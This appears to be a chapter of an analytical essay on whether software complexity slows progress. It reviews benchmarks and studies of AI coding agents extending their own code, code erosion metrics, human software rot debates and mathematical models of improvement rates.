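Near the end of their work on the C compiler, Carlini's agents often broke old features when they added new ones, but nobody recorded whether each change was taking more work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) recorded this for much smaller programs. They had agents write a program and extend it several times, and measured the cost of each extension, the tests it passed and the state of the code.

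### Thirty-six programs, extended step by step

The benchmark has 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a description of what the program should now do and extends its existing code. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, searches for code with a certain structure, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

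The descriptions cover only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the code's structure. Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, and the agent knows its earlier work only from the files. It never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. A looser "core" score covers only features that the description explicitly mentions or shows.

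The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. These low scores are weaker evidence about ageing code than they seem. Since the agents get no test results, a mistake at the second checkpoint usually stays in the program and counts against all the later ones. Some tests also cover details that agents have to infer, such as a sorting order that appears only in an example. Programmers at a firm would hear about such mistakes from their users.

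The trends within each problem are more relevant to the complexity brake. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the core score fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times. However, this may only be because the later checkpoints ask for harder features. Researchers could test this by giving some agents a well-written program at a late checkpoint and comparing them with agents that continue from their own code. Orlanski and colleagues always carried the agents' own code forward, because they wanted agents to face the consequences of their early decisions.

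### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one large function and two small ones, and a new feature needs eight more branches and 36 more lines. The agent can put them all in the large function or write four new functions:

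| | Large function | Small functions | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Complexity 15, 64 lines, mass 120 | Two with complexity 5, 16 lines, mass 20 | 120/160 = 75% |
| Feature added to the large function | Complexity 23, 100 lines, mass 230 | The same two | 230/270 = 85% |
| Feature added as four new functions | Unchanged, mass 120 | The same two, and four with complexity 3, 9 lines, mass 9 | 120/196 = 61% |

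Because of the cut-off at 10, erosion can rise sharply in a small program after a harmless edit. A function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to the numerator, but a single extra branch adds the function's whole mass.

"Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match any of a list of wasteful patterns, such as a loop that does the work of a built-in function. Lines that are both are counted once, so if 60 of 200 lines match a pattern, 30 are duplicates and 10 of these are both, verbosity is 80/200, or 40%.

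Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. In a resource management program that Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. By the last version, the agent had replaced the library with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Anyone could add an eighth option by copying a pair, but changing how all the options work would take fourteen edits.

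### How human projects compare

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby programs to major frameworks. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in these projects. Erosion in the agents' code increased by 0.0264 per checkpoint, about five times the typical increase of 0.0053 between sampled versions of a human project.

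The difference in levels is large, but the speeds are hard to compare because the steps aren't equivalent. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while the human figures come from up to 30 randomly chosen commits in each project's history. At the measured rates, erosion would rise by about 0.12 over an agent's five or six checkpoints and by about 0.15 over 30 sampled human commits. So the human projects may have declined just as far, over more steps and much more time.

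The verbosity measure also favours humans, because Orlanski and colleagues based its patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Patterns based on human programmers' bad habits might have narrowed the gap. In a fairer comparison, people would work through the same 36 problems under the same conditions, including the hidden tests.

### Newer models and tidier code

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists scores for several models released since the paper on its *SlopCode Bench* page. In the table, the scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Snorkel AI, and the others come from Orlanski and colleagues. The paper's text lists the 67.3% core score as Opus 4.5's, but its tables and Snorkel AI both list it as Opus 4.6's.

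| Model | Strictly solved | Core score | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | $2.53 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | $3.17 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | $2.17 | 0.76 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 71.9% | $4.17 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | $0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | $0.66 | 0.64 |
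| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | $0.72 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 66.3% | $1.33 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |

The best strict score has risen only from 29 checkpoints to 32. Core scores have improved more, so the newer models build more of what the descriptions specify.

Erosion dropped from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5 but rose in GPT-6 Astra, so it has not fallen steadily as models have become more capable. Both of the newest models in the table wrote code with less erosion at the higher effort setting, which cost three to four times as much. This might mean that keeping code tidy takes extra work that models don't do by default. But the leaderboard includes runs with different prompts and doesn't label them, so the prompt could also explain the difference.

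Prompts affect how much the code erodes. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt that warned against very large functions, heavy nesting and long chains of conditions. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT-5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28, both below the human average of 0.34. So both models can write code no more eroded than typical human code, at least when the prompt describes much of what the measure counts.

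Despite the better start, the two measures worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average and lowered most models' strict scores.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks leave out the people who normally direct and review an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) instead studied real projects on GitHub. It matched 806 projects that had added settings files for the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

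The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose the projects that adopt Cursor go from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,800, while the others go from 2,000 to 2,400. The others grew by a factor of 1.2, so the adopters would probably have reached 1,200 lines without Cursor. The estimated effect of Cursor is 1,800/1,200, or 50% more lines. The groups can start at different sizes, and anything that affects both equally, such as a holiday, cancels out.

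This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. He and colleagues matched projects by programming language and recent activity, and the groups' trends before adoption were similar enough to pass their tests. But matching on past activity can't rule out that teams installed Cursor just before a burst of work.

The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a tool that looks for likely faults rose by 30% and stayed high. Each project's total complexity, on a measure that penalises nested conditions, also rose and stayed high. The paper's main results put that increase at 41.6%, but its discussion gives 25%.

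Code written with Cursor was somewhat more complex than other code, but the projects' growth added more complexity. In a second model with stronger controls for code size and development speed, Cursor raised complexity by only 9% and had no clear effect on warnings.

The second model also estimates how complexity affects later work. For a project of a given size, the number of lines added in the next month is proportional to

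complexity^(−0.718)

A 41.6% rise in complexity would then reduce the number of new lines by 22%. Doubling the complexity would reduce it by 39%, although the paper gives 64.5%, which doesn't seem to follow from this coefficient. In the same model, Cursor itself multiplies new lines by 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues accept that complexity alone probably didn't end the speed-up.

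They think many developers stopped using Cursor after the early excitement. The gain persisted in months when a project changed its Cursor settings, which suggests that somebody was still using it. But changing the settings takes a commit, so those months were active by definition, which weakens this evidence. A settings file also shows only that one person tried Cursor, not how much the team used it.

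The median project had three contributors and was less than a year and a half old. Cursor and the models it used also changed quickly during the study. The results therefore apply mainly to the tools of 2024 and 2025 in small open-source projects, and don't show what happens when a large firm uses agents on a twenty-year-old system.

### Later agents and the faults they leave behind

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that write whole pull requests. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI code editors, lines added rose by 77% on average and were still well above the expected level six months later. Complexity rose by 35%. If complexity quickly cancelled the benefit of AI, the gain should have faded in these projects as well.

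However, Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents. This excludes teams that tried an agent a few times and gave up, which makes the average gain look larger and more lasting.

In 117 projects that had already used an AI editor, agents brought no lasting increase in output, while complexity rose by 43%. This is the less reliable result, because there were only 73 projects for comparison. Complexity in the 117 projects was also unusually high two months before their first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused that part of the difference.

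How long the faults last matters as much as how many there are. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined about 303,000 commits by AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, then checked whether those problems were still in the latest version. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten problems were code smells rather than errors or security holes.

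Of the tracked problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version. In one of the others, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the error three weeks later.

The 22.7% survival rate doesn't measure how much AI-written code ages, because it combines problems introduced last week with problems from two years ago, which have had much more time to disappear. Some problems also disappear because a programmer deletes the code for other reasons. We would need the survival rate of problems in human commits of the same age in the same projects to tell whether AI-written code builds up debt faster than human code.

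### Large code and tangled code

If AI-written code tends to become tangled, it may also become harder for an agent to extend. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between the state of the code at one checkpoint and the agent's results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the code | Correlation with tests passed next | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost |
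|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the next extension worked. Program size predicted failure and cost better, though it was still only weakly related to failure. Part of the link between size and cost may come from checkpoint order, since programs are largest when agents reach the last and possibly hardest requests.

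With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less than half as eroded, but it strictly solved only 18 checkpoints instead of 29, and each one cost 11% more. This also suggests that tangled code was not the main obstacle. However, the prompt may have made the model focus less on correctness, which would hide some of the benefit of tidier code. The problems also end after three to eight checkpoints, perhaps too soon for the benefits of tidying to outweigh its drawbacks.

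These results don't show that agents are unaffected by structure. Erosion measures how complexity is spread among functions, not coupling, so it would miss the forty modules that all read the same stored date. Agents do seem to struggle with longer sequences of work. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38% in EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains agents' work across 98 milestones. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI also raised output less in older repositories. Size, tangling or task difficulty could explain either result.

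A better experiment would have agents make the same change to two versions of a program that behave identically, one tidy and one tangled. Repeating this with programs of several sizes would separate the effect of tangling from the effect of size.

### Training, incentives or a lasting limit

He and colleagues suggest that models write overly complicated code because their training rewards passing tests more than readability. A model trained on separate tasks never has to extend its own work, so its training doesn't teach it what makes code easy to extend. This fits the uneven erosion scores of successive models. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.5 but did not write tidier code, which suggests that tidiness doesn't come automatically with ability. A direct test of the explanation would be to train models on long sequences of changes, in which a bad early decision lowers the later scores.

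The agents also had little incentive to refactor. The standard prompt contained a request for a program that meets the description, followed by "That is all you need to do," with no mention that more requests would follow. A human contractor with those instructions might also put each new feature wherever it fitted most quickly, which would arguably be the right choice.

Missing instructions don't fully explain the decline. A second prompt in the study told the agents to plan first and to refactor at the end of every checkpoint. Their code again started out better but still got worse. The agents may have refactored only the code they had just written, or made only cosmetic changes. Nobody has reported what happens in this benchmark when a separate agent spends a whole checkpoint restructuring the code. One of Carlini's agents did similar work when it removed duplicated code from the compiler.

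Of these problems, the rising cost per checkpoint is the most likely to persist as models improve. Like the compiler's agents, these agents start with no memory of earlier work, so they have more to read as the program grows. Good structure could let an agent skip most of the files, and a model that remembered its earlier work could skip more. Opus 5.5 at medium effort already achieves a higher core score than Opus 4.7 at less than half the cost per checkpoint. But the leaderboard gives only average costs, not how much more the last checkpoint costs than the first.

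## Whether the slowdown lies in the software or in its human authors

When AI agents kept extending their own programs in SlopCodeBench, the last step cost 2.2 times as much as the first. The state of the code, the harder requests or the agents' lack of memory could each explain that. The claim that complexity slows down every designer is easier to judge in parts, because it rests on four premises:

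1. A more capable system needs more interacting parts.
2. Interactions between parts make each improvement more expensive.
3. Better tools, modular design and extra designers don't make up for the increase.
4. All of this applies to any designer, human or not.

If all four are true, progress slows for everyone. If only the last is false, progress still slows for people, but AI designers may avoid the slowdown.

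### More parts and more connections

The telephone switch is the best evidence that more capable systems need more interacting parts. Developers had mostly changed two groups of its modules separately, but over eight years of new features the two groups merged into one.

Linux is the most damaging case for the claim that greater capability requires more connections per part. The kernel came to support far more hardware, mainly through drivers that rely on a shared core but hardly on each other. If each driver has five connections to the core, a thousand drivers have 5,000, but someone writing the next driver still deals with only five. Greater capability probably does add connections in total, but it doesn't have to add any to the average part, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. A change to the core, however, may affect every driver.

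### What the connections cost

The best evidence that interactions make improvements take more work comes from the seL4 kernel. A feature that made up less than 5% of its code took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

Brooks described where such costs could lead in a passage that *Producing Systems That Do Not Rot* (2012) quotes. Repairs damage a program's structure, so programmers spend more and more of their effort on flaws that earlier repairs introduced, until each step forward comes with a step back. Suppose each repair introduces *r* new faults on average. Getting rid of one fault and all its descendants then takes

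1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

repairs. That is 1.25 repairs if *r* is 0.2, two if it is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. At 1, the repairs never end. Coupling raises *r*, but so does a programmer's ignorance of the code, so the same program could be beyond repair for one designer and manageable for another.

SlopCodeBench is the strongest evidence here against the view that the slowdown lies in the software, since the tangling it measured had almost no relation to whether an agent's next extension worked. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with a similar result. Agents made messy copies of three clean programs and clean copies of three messy ones, without changing what the programs did. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version and passed the same share of hidden tests on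 both. On the cleaner versions, however, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so their employer would have preferred a larger effect than the small one they found. For human programmers, Tornhill and Borg reported that issues in the worst files took 124% longer to resolve. If both figures were right, messy code would slow people far more than it slows agents. But the human figure comes from comparing files that may have done different jobs, while the two versions of each program in the agent experiment shared an architecture. The experiment therefore shows little about coupling between modules, where the trouble should arise if the structural explanation is right.

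*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an agent's earlier code from the difficulty of the next task. The study used sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own.

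Most of this loss came from faults. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed a test for an earlier change, and only 1.9% of the attempts from those starting points ended with every test passing. That doesn't mean the agents couldn't have repaired the faults, because they never saw the tests and nobody asked them to fix earlier work. Where all the earlier tests passed and the next task wasn't already done, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

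So agents' code, when it worked, was no harder for agents to extend than human code. But half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and three changes may be too few for bad structure to matter. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that building on agents' code lowered later success more often than building on human code did. The usual measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was small, unintended changes in its behavior.

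### Whether designers can keep up

OS/360 provides the strongest support for the idea that tools and staff can't offset the rising effort needed to change a large system. Its programmers kept handling about 11 modules a day through large changes in staffing, methods and tools. AI tools may be a recent parallel, since they have increased the number of lines developers change by much more than the number of releases.

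Linux is also evidence against this premise, because its growing number of contributors kept adding to it at an increasing rate. Mozilla's programmers showed that a redesign can reduce coupling in a large existing program. In the GitHub projects, a team twice as large produced 58% to 74% more in total, even though each member produced less. Extra designers clearly help, but whether they help enough depends on how fast the required effort grows.

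An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) claims that AI repeals Brooks's law, and reports that the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other technology companies. That figure is weak evidence of how well large teams write software, because revenue per employee also depends on prices, demand and how much a company spends on computers.

There is less evidence on whether every designer faces the same slowdown. The rising cost of SlopCodeBench's checkpoints supports the idea, because the agents' memory and working habits differ considerably from a person's. The strongest evidence against it is the C compiler, where earlier models got stuck sooner on the same task, so the point at which progress stalled depended on the designer.

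### Small memories and long reading

In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra said that a competent programmer is "fully aware of the strictly limited size of his own skull" and therefore avoids clever tricks. Psychologists usually estimate that people can hold four to seven separate items in mind at once. Experts can hold more information by treating a familiar pattern as a single item, but a programmer following a dozen values through unfamiliar code has to write some of them down.

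AI agents are also limited in how much code they can consider at once. A context window holds far more than the seven items often attributed to human working memory, but at roughly ten tokens a line, the Linux kernel would take up about 400 million tokens, so an agent has to choose what to read, as a person does. In *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to find the relevant code and start editing early, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash explored for longer and then alternated between small edits and tests. The longer runs didn't consistently give better results.

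Developers spend much of their working day reading. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies over two weeks, 3,148 hours in total. The developers spent about 58% of that time understanding programs, including reading documents and web pages. Senior developers spent a smaller share than juniors. The share was larger in projects that had already released their software than in those still developing a first version.

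We would expect these differences if much of the difficulty lies in the reader and older programs are harder to understand. However, only three of the seven projects had released their software, and changing released software involves more reading of existing code. The time spent understanding code was also estimated from signs such as a drifting mouse pointer, and the recording tool left out meetings. Earlier studies put the share of time spent on understanding between 35% and 70%.

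If programmers spend 58% of their time understanding programs, one who understood every program instantly but did everything else at human speed would produce about 2.4 times as much (1/0.42). A larger gain would also require faster editing and testing.

Agents read much faster than people, but they still have to do the reading. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about four million tokens for one task in a standard benchmark, most of them input. Part of that input is repeated, because the model receives the same conversation again at every step.

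Reading more code may not be enough to understand a large system. *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, based on Levy and Feitelson's interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers, argues that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding its code. A wider context window helps an agent see more code at once, but the agent may still not learn why the designers divided the system as they did if nobody wrote the reasons down.

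### Departing staff and neglected tidying

When experienced programmers leave, they take unwritten knowledge with them. Brooks listed this among the effects of complexity, and Sturtevant associated complex code with a tenfold increase in staff turnover, so complexity and turnover may make each other worse.

Copying AI agents could eliminate almost all of the time that Brooks's newcomers took from their experienced colleagues. Once one agent has read a program, its operator can save the conversation and start a hundred agents from that point, though each copy would have less room left in its context window.

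In practice, many agents are worse off than people here. The compiler's agents forgot everything at the end of each session, so the project in effect replaced its whole staff several times a day. Agents can make up for this with written notes. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) recorded coding agents reading or searching for documents 1,615 times and writing or editing them 1,401 times. In the step after reading a document, an agent usually reasoned or read more, much as a newcomer would, and almost never edited code.

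People also neglect refactoring because it takes time away from new features. Agents could make it quick enough to do constantly, which would remove one of the main reasons code gets worse. But *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' refactorings were mainly superficial changes, such as adding annotations.

The messy programs that Trivedi and Schmitt's agents cleaned show the same pattern:

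| Program | Warnings before cleaning | Warnings after cleaning | Fall in warnings | Fall in complexity per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commons-bcel | 2,711 | 694 | 74% | 5% |
| genie | 1,262 | 152 | 88% | 6% |
| ckan | 3,632 | 1,006 | 72% | 9% |

The agents eliminated most of the code checker's warnings but very little of the complexity. When they split up a huge function, its branches mostly moved to smaller functions, and they left a few of the largest structures alone. But they had been assigned only to work through a list of warnings, not to redesign anything. Cheap refactoring could still offer a way out of the slowdown if agents learn to redesign programs well.

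### What would trouble any designer

Some difficulties are the same whether a person or a machine writes the program. The number of possible combinations of states multiplies as parts are added, although ordinary tests can find most faults without covering every combination.

Other work has to happen in order. Suppose a fault takes 100 steps to track down, and each step is a ten-minute test that depends on the result of the one before. The search takes almost 17 hours, whether one agent works on it or a thousand. A better designer may need fewer steps or think of a better test, as Carlini did when he found a way for his agents to look for different bugs at once. But some tests involve waiting for real users or physical equipment, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait.

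Requirements also come from outside, as when the telephone switch had to support mobile phones, and no payroll program can contain next year's tax law. This is a strong reason to expect that work on software never ends, but a weaker reason to expect each change to take more effort than the last. A new tax rate may be as easy to enter in the program's thirtieth year as in its first. The effort rises when a new requirement doesn't fit the structure built for earlier ones.

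### Hanson on software rot

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that this misfit gets worse with age in almost any complex system. He hypothesizes that as a system adapts to its circumstances, it becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He has applied this idea to software, product designs, species and brains. If he is right, AI systems that write software would face the problem both in the programs they write and in themselves.

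The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed with Hanson in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015). He pointed to Linux and the Apache web server, which programmers have changed constantly and which he considers far more flexible than they used to be. He credited this flexibility to modularity, layers of abstraction and extensive testing. If updates made software rigid, he argued, every new company would have to write its own web server and database. He also argued that if Hanson were right, people should be able to measure a program's "age", and heavily developed programs should age faster than ones left alone, though he believed the opposite.

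Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. He suggested that Linux and Apache could grow old and large because they never had to change their core architecture. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again.

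This fits Linux's drivers very well, since they are content in Hanson's sense. But the argument could explain any outcome, because whether a program survives can be taken as proof of whether its architecture suited the new environment. Linux began on one kind of PC and now runs phones and much of the internet, which looks like a big change of environment. To test Hanson's claim, someone would have to judge how far the requirements had changed without looking at how the program fared.

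One commenter on Lemire's post supported Hanson's side with a case from another telephone company, Nortel. The commenter said that almost everything in Nortel's switching software depended on everything else, and compared refactoring it to changing the wheels of a moving truck. The commenter partly blamed programmers' habit of writing a new feature by copying a colleague's similar one and modifying the bits they understood. The commenter expected very capable software-writing systems to avoid this problem, though today's agents also duplicate a lot of code.

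Hanson returned to the subject in a 2025 podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. Scalable Path's summary of the interview, *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, describes later changes as becoming "exponentially harder". The closest evidence for this comes from OS/360. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks summarised Belady and Lehman's finding that the number of modules affected by each release grew exponentially, while the total number grew only linearly. But a count of modules doesn't measure hours of work, and the studies of Linux, the telephone switch and agents' code don't show exponential growth in the effort per change. Scalable Path also reports that Hanson doubts complete rewrites are a good remedy, because the old system keeps changing while programmers build the new one. The Bun port largely avoids this objection because it took only 11 days,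 which left little time for the old system to change. But the port kept Bun's architecture, so it would not have removed the kind of rot Hanson has in mind.

### A model of improvement by trial and error

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, showed mathematically how connections between components could slow progress. In their model, a product has *n* components, each with its own cost, and changing a component affects *d* components, including itself. Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

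1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the *d* components that it affects.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

Suppose that *d* is 1 and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a component now costs 0.1, one attempt in ten improves it. Once it costs 0.05, only one in twenty does. If *d* is 3, all three new costs have to be low at the same time, and the chance of beating a small total *C* is proportional to *C*³. Halving the total therefore makes success eight times rarer. In the long run, after *t* attempts,

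cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and is 1 in this example. To halve the cost, the total number of attempts has to grow by a factor of 2^(*γd*). For a product whose cost has fallen to $100 after 1,000 attempts, that gives:

| Components affected by each change | Total attempts to reach $50 | Total attempts to reach $25 |
|---|---|---|
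| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 4.1 million |

In this model, the number of components, *n*, doesn't appear in the exponent. It affects how long improvement takes to get going, but a huge product with few connections per part eventually improves at the same rate as a small one.

When some components have more connections than others, the component that is hardest to improve slows the improvement of the whole product. A component can improve through any change that affects it, but it is most likely to improve through the change that affects the fewest others. In one simulation, one component could improve only through changes that affected at least four components, while every other component could improve through changes that affected fewer. That component came to account for most of the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and occasionally dropped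 sharply. A manager who wants faster progress should therefore first separate the most entangled component from the others.

McNerney and colleagues assume a blind search, in which each attempt ignores what earlier attempts revealed, and they say that an intelligent designer should do better. They also keep the connections fixed, whereas a real designer can redraw them, as Parnas recommended. *γ* also depends partly on the designers, since it reflects how good they are at finding improvements. If better designers halved it to 0.5, with *d* still at 3, halving the cost would take 2.8 times as many attempts instead of eight times as many.

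The model therefore supports the idea of a universal brake less than it first appears to. Improvement slows even when *d* is 1 and no components interact, because the easy gains run out. Interactions slow it further, but they don't build up over time as they do in Lehman's account. McNerney and colleagues suggested a test that compares the connections in real products with the history of their costs, but they hadn't carried it out.

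### Rising costs and growing capacity

Even if every improvement costs more than the last, progress doesn't have to slow. The number of improvements a year is the designers' capacity for work divided by the cost of an improvement. Suppose designers make 100 improvements this year and the cost of each rises by 20% a year:

| Yearly growth in capacity | Improvements per year after ten years |
|---|---|
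| None | 16 |
| 10% | 42 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 931 |

Progress slows only if designers' capacity grows more slowly than the effort each improvement takes. That effort rises with the number of improvements already made rather than with time, so faster designers also reach the harder ones sooner. If each improvement makes the next one take 1% more effort, the effort grows exponentially and doubles after 70 improvements. Designers whose capacity doubles every year can then keep making about 70 improvements a year indefinitely. If their capacity stays the same, they make fewer each year.

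The model of McNerney and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. With *γd* at 3, the total number of attempts must grow eightfold to halve the cost. At a constant number of attempts a year, a product that reached its present cost in one year takes seven more years to halve it and another 56 to halve it again. If the total instead doubles every year, each halving takes three years. More connections would then make each halving take longer, but the time per halving would stay constant.

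For this calculation, capacity has to include everything an improvement needs. A shortage of reviewers, equipment, testing time or information from customers can hold an improvement back, no matter how fast agents write code.

The calculation changes again if the designers are improving themselves. In *New report*, which announced his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system can do after it applies its thinking to faster computers or better designs for minds.

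If each improvement raises an AI system's capacity by 5% but the next one takes 3% more work, improvements come faster and faster, and the hundredth takes about a seventh as long as the first. If the work rises by 8% each time instead, the hundredth takes about 16 times as long as the first. Whether such a system speeds up or slows down depends on a difference of a few percentage points, and nobody has measured either figure for a real system.
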